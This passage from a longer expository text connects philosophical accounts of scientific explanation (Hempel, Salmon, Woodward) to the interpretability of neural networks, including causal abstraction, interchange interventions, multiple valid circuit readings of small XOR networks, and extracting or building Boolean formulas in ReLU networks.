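It is harder to decide whether the rule is a law. Hempel gave the example that all members of a certain school board in 1964 were bald, which is a general statement but not a law. Even if it is true, it doesn't explain why any of them was bald. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to separate laws from general statements that just happen to be true, and philosophers still disagree about how to do it. A rule derived from the records of 1,000 patients may likewise be correct only for those patients.

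### Correct deductions that explain nothing

If we know the angle of the sun and that light travels in straight lines, we can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can also derive the height of the pole from the length of its shadow. The second derivation meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for an explanation, but it doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

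The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave another counterexample. John Jones regularly takes birth-control pills, no man who does so becomes pregnant, and therefore Jones doesn't become pregnant. Every statement is true, but the pills aren't the reason Jones doesn't become pregnant. Salmon concluded that irrelevant facts ruin an explanation, even though they do no harm in an argument.

A solver can remove some irrelevant conditions from a rule. In Jones's case, being a man is enough, so a minimal sufficient reason leaves out the pills. But this doesn't work if the solver considers only realistic inputs, as in the example of the lung shadow and the hospital's stamp.

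Rules about hidden units can have the same problem as the flagpole example. Suppose units u and v both detect a shadow on the lung and always have the same values, but only u has a weight leading to the output. The rule "diseased if v is above 0.5" predicts every output, although v affects none of them, and watching the network run won't reveal the mistake. Probabilities alone can't define relevance either, though Salmon once tried to define it that way, counting a factor as relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome. If A causes B and B causes C, the three can show the same pattern of dependence as when B causes both A and C. To find out which is the case, someone has to change A and see whether C changes.

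### Explanations as answers about change

James Woodward's account of explanation starts from such changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E on this account if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a change to C that can affect E only through C, as in a randomised experiment. As in Hempel's account, an explanation needs a general relationship and particular conditions that together imply the outcome. But the relationship must also correctly describe how the outcome would change if the conditions changed. Taking away Jones's pills would not change the outcome, so the pills don't explain it. Similarly, tilting the ground to lengthen the flagpole's shadow would not make the pole taller.

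Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, requires only that the relationship be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under a relevant range of changes; it doesn't have to be a law. For example, a spring's pull is proportional to its extension until someone stretches it so far that it breaks. An extracted rule can likewise explain decisions without covering every possible input, but whoever offers the rule should state its range and test it within that range.

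Agreement on recorded cases cannot replace this test. The rule "diseased if there is a shadow" agrees with the stamp-following network on every recorded scan, but on only two of the four possible combinations of shadow and stamp. Someone could discover the disagreement by editing scans, without looking inside the network.

The philosophers Franklin-Hall and Weslake object that Woodward's view makes the most detailed account the best one, because more detail always answers more questions about how changes would affect the outcome. The ideal explanation of a network's decision would then be a printout of all its multiplications. Michael Strevens avoids this by removing every detail that makes no difference to the outcome. His account would omit the exact value of a weight, for example, if a slightly different value led to the same decision. This seems closer to what people want from a formula,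 although a large network may have thousands of details that do make a difference.

### Why this and not that?

The computer scientist Tim Miller argues that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan when the applicant earns less than $40,000 and owes more than $10,000. Ana earns $30,000 and owes $15,000, so she is refused. Her neighbour also earns $30,000 but owes only $5,000, and gets the loan. Her cousin owes $15,000 but earns $50,000, and gets it too. Ana's debt explains why the bank refused her and not her neighbour, while her income explains why it refused her and not her cousin.

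The full rule contains both answers, but to pick one, someone has to know which comparison Ana has in mind. With several classes, answering may also require the scores, as it did when the formulas for two gull species were both true.

### Matching the inner steps

A formula with the right truth table correctly predicts the decision for every change to the true-or-false inputs, so in Woodward's sense it explains how the decision depends on them. It may still be wrong about the steps between the inputs and the decision. Causal abstraction applies the same kind of test to hidden units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to answer the old question of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation.

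A common version of the test works like this:

1. For each intermediate step of the formula, researchers choose a group of hidden units and a mapping that turns their activations into the value of that step.
2. They run the network on one input but replace the activations of one group with those it has on a second input.
3. They make the corresponding replacement in the formula.
4. They compare the two outputs.

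This is an interchange intervention, and the share of replacements for which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy. For a perfect match, it makes no difference whether we change the network and then translate the result, or translate the change first and make it in the formula. Geiger and colleagues write this as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the formula, and i is a change to the network. The function τ maps the network's values to the formula's, and ω maps i to the corresponding change in the formula.

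The two small XOR networks show what the test adds to fidelity. XOR can be written as "(a and not b) or (not a and b)" or as "(a or b) and not (a and b)", and both formulas have perfect fidelity to both networks.

| a | b | First network: h1, h2 | Second network: k1, k2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the first network, we can read h1 as "a or b" and h2 as "a and b", counting each as true when it is above 0. Suppose we run the network on (0,1) but replace h2 with its value from (1,1). The output is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which counts as 0 if we set the threshold at 0.5. Making the same replacement in the second formula gives "1 and not 1", which is also 0. All the other replacements match too, so the second formula describes this network's inner steps.

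No mapping can make the first formula fit this network's hidden layer. The formula includes the step "a and not b", which is 0 for (0,1) and 1 for (1,0), but both inputs produce the same hidden values. In the second network, units k1 and k2 match the first formula, but the hidden layer can't match the second formula because (0,0) and (1,1) produce the same hidden values, while "a or b" is 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (1,1).

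Sometimes a network has two correct descriptions that differ only in detail. In the second network, k1 and k2 are both 0 exactly when a and b are the same, so we can also treat the pair as a single step that checks whether a and b are the same. Geiger and colleagues use pairs of units like this in a larger example with four inputs. The network has to determine whether the first two are the same, whether the last two are the same, and whether those two answers agree.

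In networks that learned this task from data, however, Geiger and other colleagues found no groups of individual units that matched the two comparisons. They did find a match after rotating the layer's activations, which replaces the units with weighted mixtures of them, like the sums and differences of ears and whiskers in the cat example.

### Thousands of readings of one small network

These tests would be more informative if only one formula could pass them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one could, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways.

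The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers tested every possible part of the network by deleting the rest and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 such circuits. For each one, they worked through the layers in order, looking for logic gates that fitted the activations of the remaining units. This produced 45,543 complete interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

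The second strategy starts with a formula and uses interchange interventions to look for units that carry out its steps. The researchers counted 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT with up to three levels. They tested only two on this network and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match for a formula, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because it left fewer units unused. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

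In this problem, the network is fixed and each explanation is meant to cover everything it does. That makes it different from having several sufficient reasons for one decision, or from getting a new rule after each training run.

Part of the problem is that the tests are easy to pass. A network could run both small XOR networks side by side, average their outputs, and count anything above 0.25 as 1. If we delete either half, the other half still gives 0.5 when XOR is 1 and 0 otherwise, so each half passes as a complete circuit even though the network uses both. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out, which would rule out each half as an explanation here. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because in their experiments more than one explanation still remained.

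All of these readings compute XOR, so they give the same output when an input changes and differ only in the steps in between. A loan applicant who wants to know what would have led to approval could use any of them, but an engineer who wants to edit the network needs one whose steps match the network's. In the first small XOR network, for example, switching off h2 turns XOR into OR. The engineer could predict this from "(a or b) and not (a and b)", but not from the other formula, which has no step that corresponds to h2.

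### When the mapping does the work

The mapping can also supply a step that the network doesn't have. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the four-input task with two intermediate units. One is on when the first two inputs are the same, and the other holds the final answer. No unit compares the last two inputs separately. But we can recover that comparison by checking whether the two units have the same value, and with suitable changes to the circuit we can make every intervention match. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we should say that this circuit carries out both comparisons.

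Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, take this to its limit. They prove that any algorithm for a task perfectly fits any network that solves the task, provided that the mapping can be as complicated as necessary and four other conditions hold:

- the possible inputs form a list, as texts and digital images do;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart;
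- in every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's steps in order.

The result depends on each input producing its own pattern of activations. A complicated enough mapping can then recover the input from this pattern, compute the algorithm's steps, and produce new activations that make the rest of the network give the required output. The result doesn't apply to the two small XOR networks because their hidden layers give two inputs the same values. Larger networks probably lose much less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers, the usual type of language model, almost certainly meet the second condition before training.

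Their experiments went beyond the theorem by testing networks that couldn't do the task. On the four-input task, flexible mappings reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy with random, untrained weights. Another test used four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. After a story about Juana and Kristi that ends with "Kristi gave it to", the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks one. Only the two largest models learned this task, but flexible mappings fitted the algorithm to all four, and the fit was perfect before training. An untrained model can't be following the algorithm, so the fit must have come from the mapping.

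### Choosing between accounts

One response is to restrict the mappings, usually to linear ones, which use only weighted sums. Linear mappings are a sensible choice because the next layer also begins by computing weighted sums, so it can easily use information stored this way. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the fit of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mappings fit almost perfectly from the start. However, researchers have found small networks that store sequences nonlinearly, and a linear mapping would miss steps that rely on such storage. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too. Networks made of logic gates allow a stricter rule, since each unit can stand for its own gate without any mapping.

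Another response is to test the mapping on interventions unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it fit poorly. This agrees with Woodward's idea of invariance, since a mapping that works only for familiar names hasn't captured a general step. The test cases must be different enough from the training cases, because the flexible mappings had worked on unseen examples of the same kind.

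One can also accept several accounts. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider this approach reasonable if an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network. It is less convincing when two accounts predict different results for the same intervention, because at least one must be wrong.

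The best-fitting formula may not be the best explanation. Suppose a network almost always carries out the comparisons in the four-input task correctly but treats one unusual pair of different inputs as the same. A formula that includes this exception would fit better, but Geiger and colleagues point out that the simpler formula may explain more, because it lets us describe the exception as a mistake. We can then say that the output was wrong because the network treated the pair as a match.

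### Reading a known formula from trained weights

In a few cases, researchers know which formula a network should have learned and can find it in the weights. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer on formulas such as "(x3 and x11) or (x9 and x13) or …". Their main example has 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and eight ANDs, with each input in exactly one AND.

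A unit can compute "x3 and x11" as ReLU(x3 + x11 − 1), just as h2 does for a and b in the first small XOR network. In the trained network, several units compute it together. Both x3 and x11 have positive weights to the same six units (0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15). Unit 4 also responds to three other pairs, so its activation alone doesn't identify the pair. But x3 and x4, which belong to different pairs, share only units 0 and 4, so together they produce a much weaker signal. The network had enough units for each pair to have its own, but training produced overlapping groups.

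Adler and colleagues recover the formula without looking at any activations. They ignore the signs of the first-layer weights and match each input with the one whose weights are most similar. There are about two million ways to pair 16 inputs. They tested the method on networks of several sizes, with ten random formulas for each setting. It was almost always right when the network had been trained on enough examples to make few errors on new ones.

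The formula leaves out part of the mechanism, the hidden units with negative weights to the output. These units push the output towards "false" when one member of a pair is on without the other. The training and test inputs also had only two to six variables on, so the results don't show whether the network follows the formula when seven or eight are on.

### Building the network from the formula

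The match can be exact if the formula comes first. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, published such a method in September 2026. It learns from some of the rows of a truth table:

1. The program finds the inputs that have the most influence on the errors that remain, up to a limit such as six. It estimates influence from pairs of training examples that differ in only one input.
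2. It makes a small truth table for these inputs, using the majority when examples disagree.
3. A standard program called Espresso turns the table into a short OR of ANDs.
4. The program combines this formula with the previous ones by XOR, so that it corrects their errors, and repeats the process up to 20 times.
5. It replaces each gate with a small group of ReLU units that computes the gate exactly.

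If s is the number of inputs that are on, OR becomes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). For two inputs, the XOR group is the first small XOR network with a ReLU on its output. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that the finished network gives the same output as the circuit for every combination of true and false inputs. They claim that each group of units computes a known gate, not that each unit has its own meaning. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs between 0 and 1, and further training can break it.

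The guarantee also doesn't show that the circuit is the right rule for the task. The researchers tested the method on random rules that depended on eight inputs and compared it with ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth and width.

| Inputs | Most inputs per correction | Training examples | Accuracy, circuit network | Accuracy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
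| 15 | 6 | 500 | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 6 | 4,000 | 83.8% | 100% |
| 20 | 6 | all 1,048,576 | 91.8% | 100% |
| 23 | 6 | 4,000 | 60.7% | 93.2% |

The method did best when each correction could use all eight relevant inputs. With a limit of six, it didn't recover the whole rule even from the complete truth table. In the last row, the circuit matches the network perfectly, but the network is wrong about 39% of the time. The circuit may also be hard to read, because up to 20 formulas joined by XOR can reverse one another's results.

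Both projects had advantages that most networks don't offer. Their inputs were already true or false, so nobody had to work out what a pixel pattern or a hidden unit stood for. The networks were small, and the researchers knew or chose the form of the answer in advance. Adler and colleagues only had to find the pairs, and Ghoukasian and Kratsios built the network themselves. Even so, Adler and colleagues' networks began to make errors on their training data once there were as many four-input ANDs as hidden units. Ghoukasian and Kratsios don't yet know what should replace AND, OR and XOR for tasks whose outputs are numbers instead of true or false.
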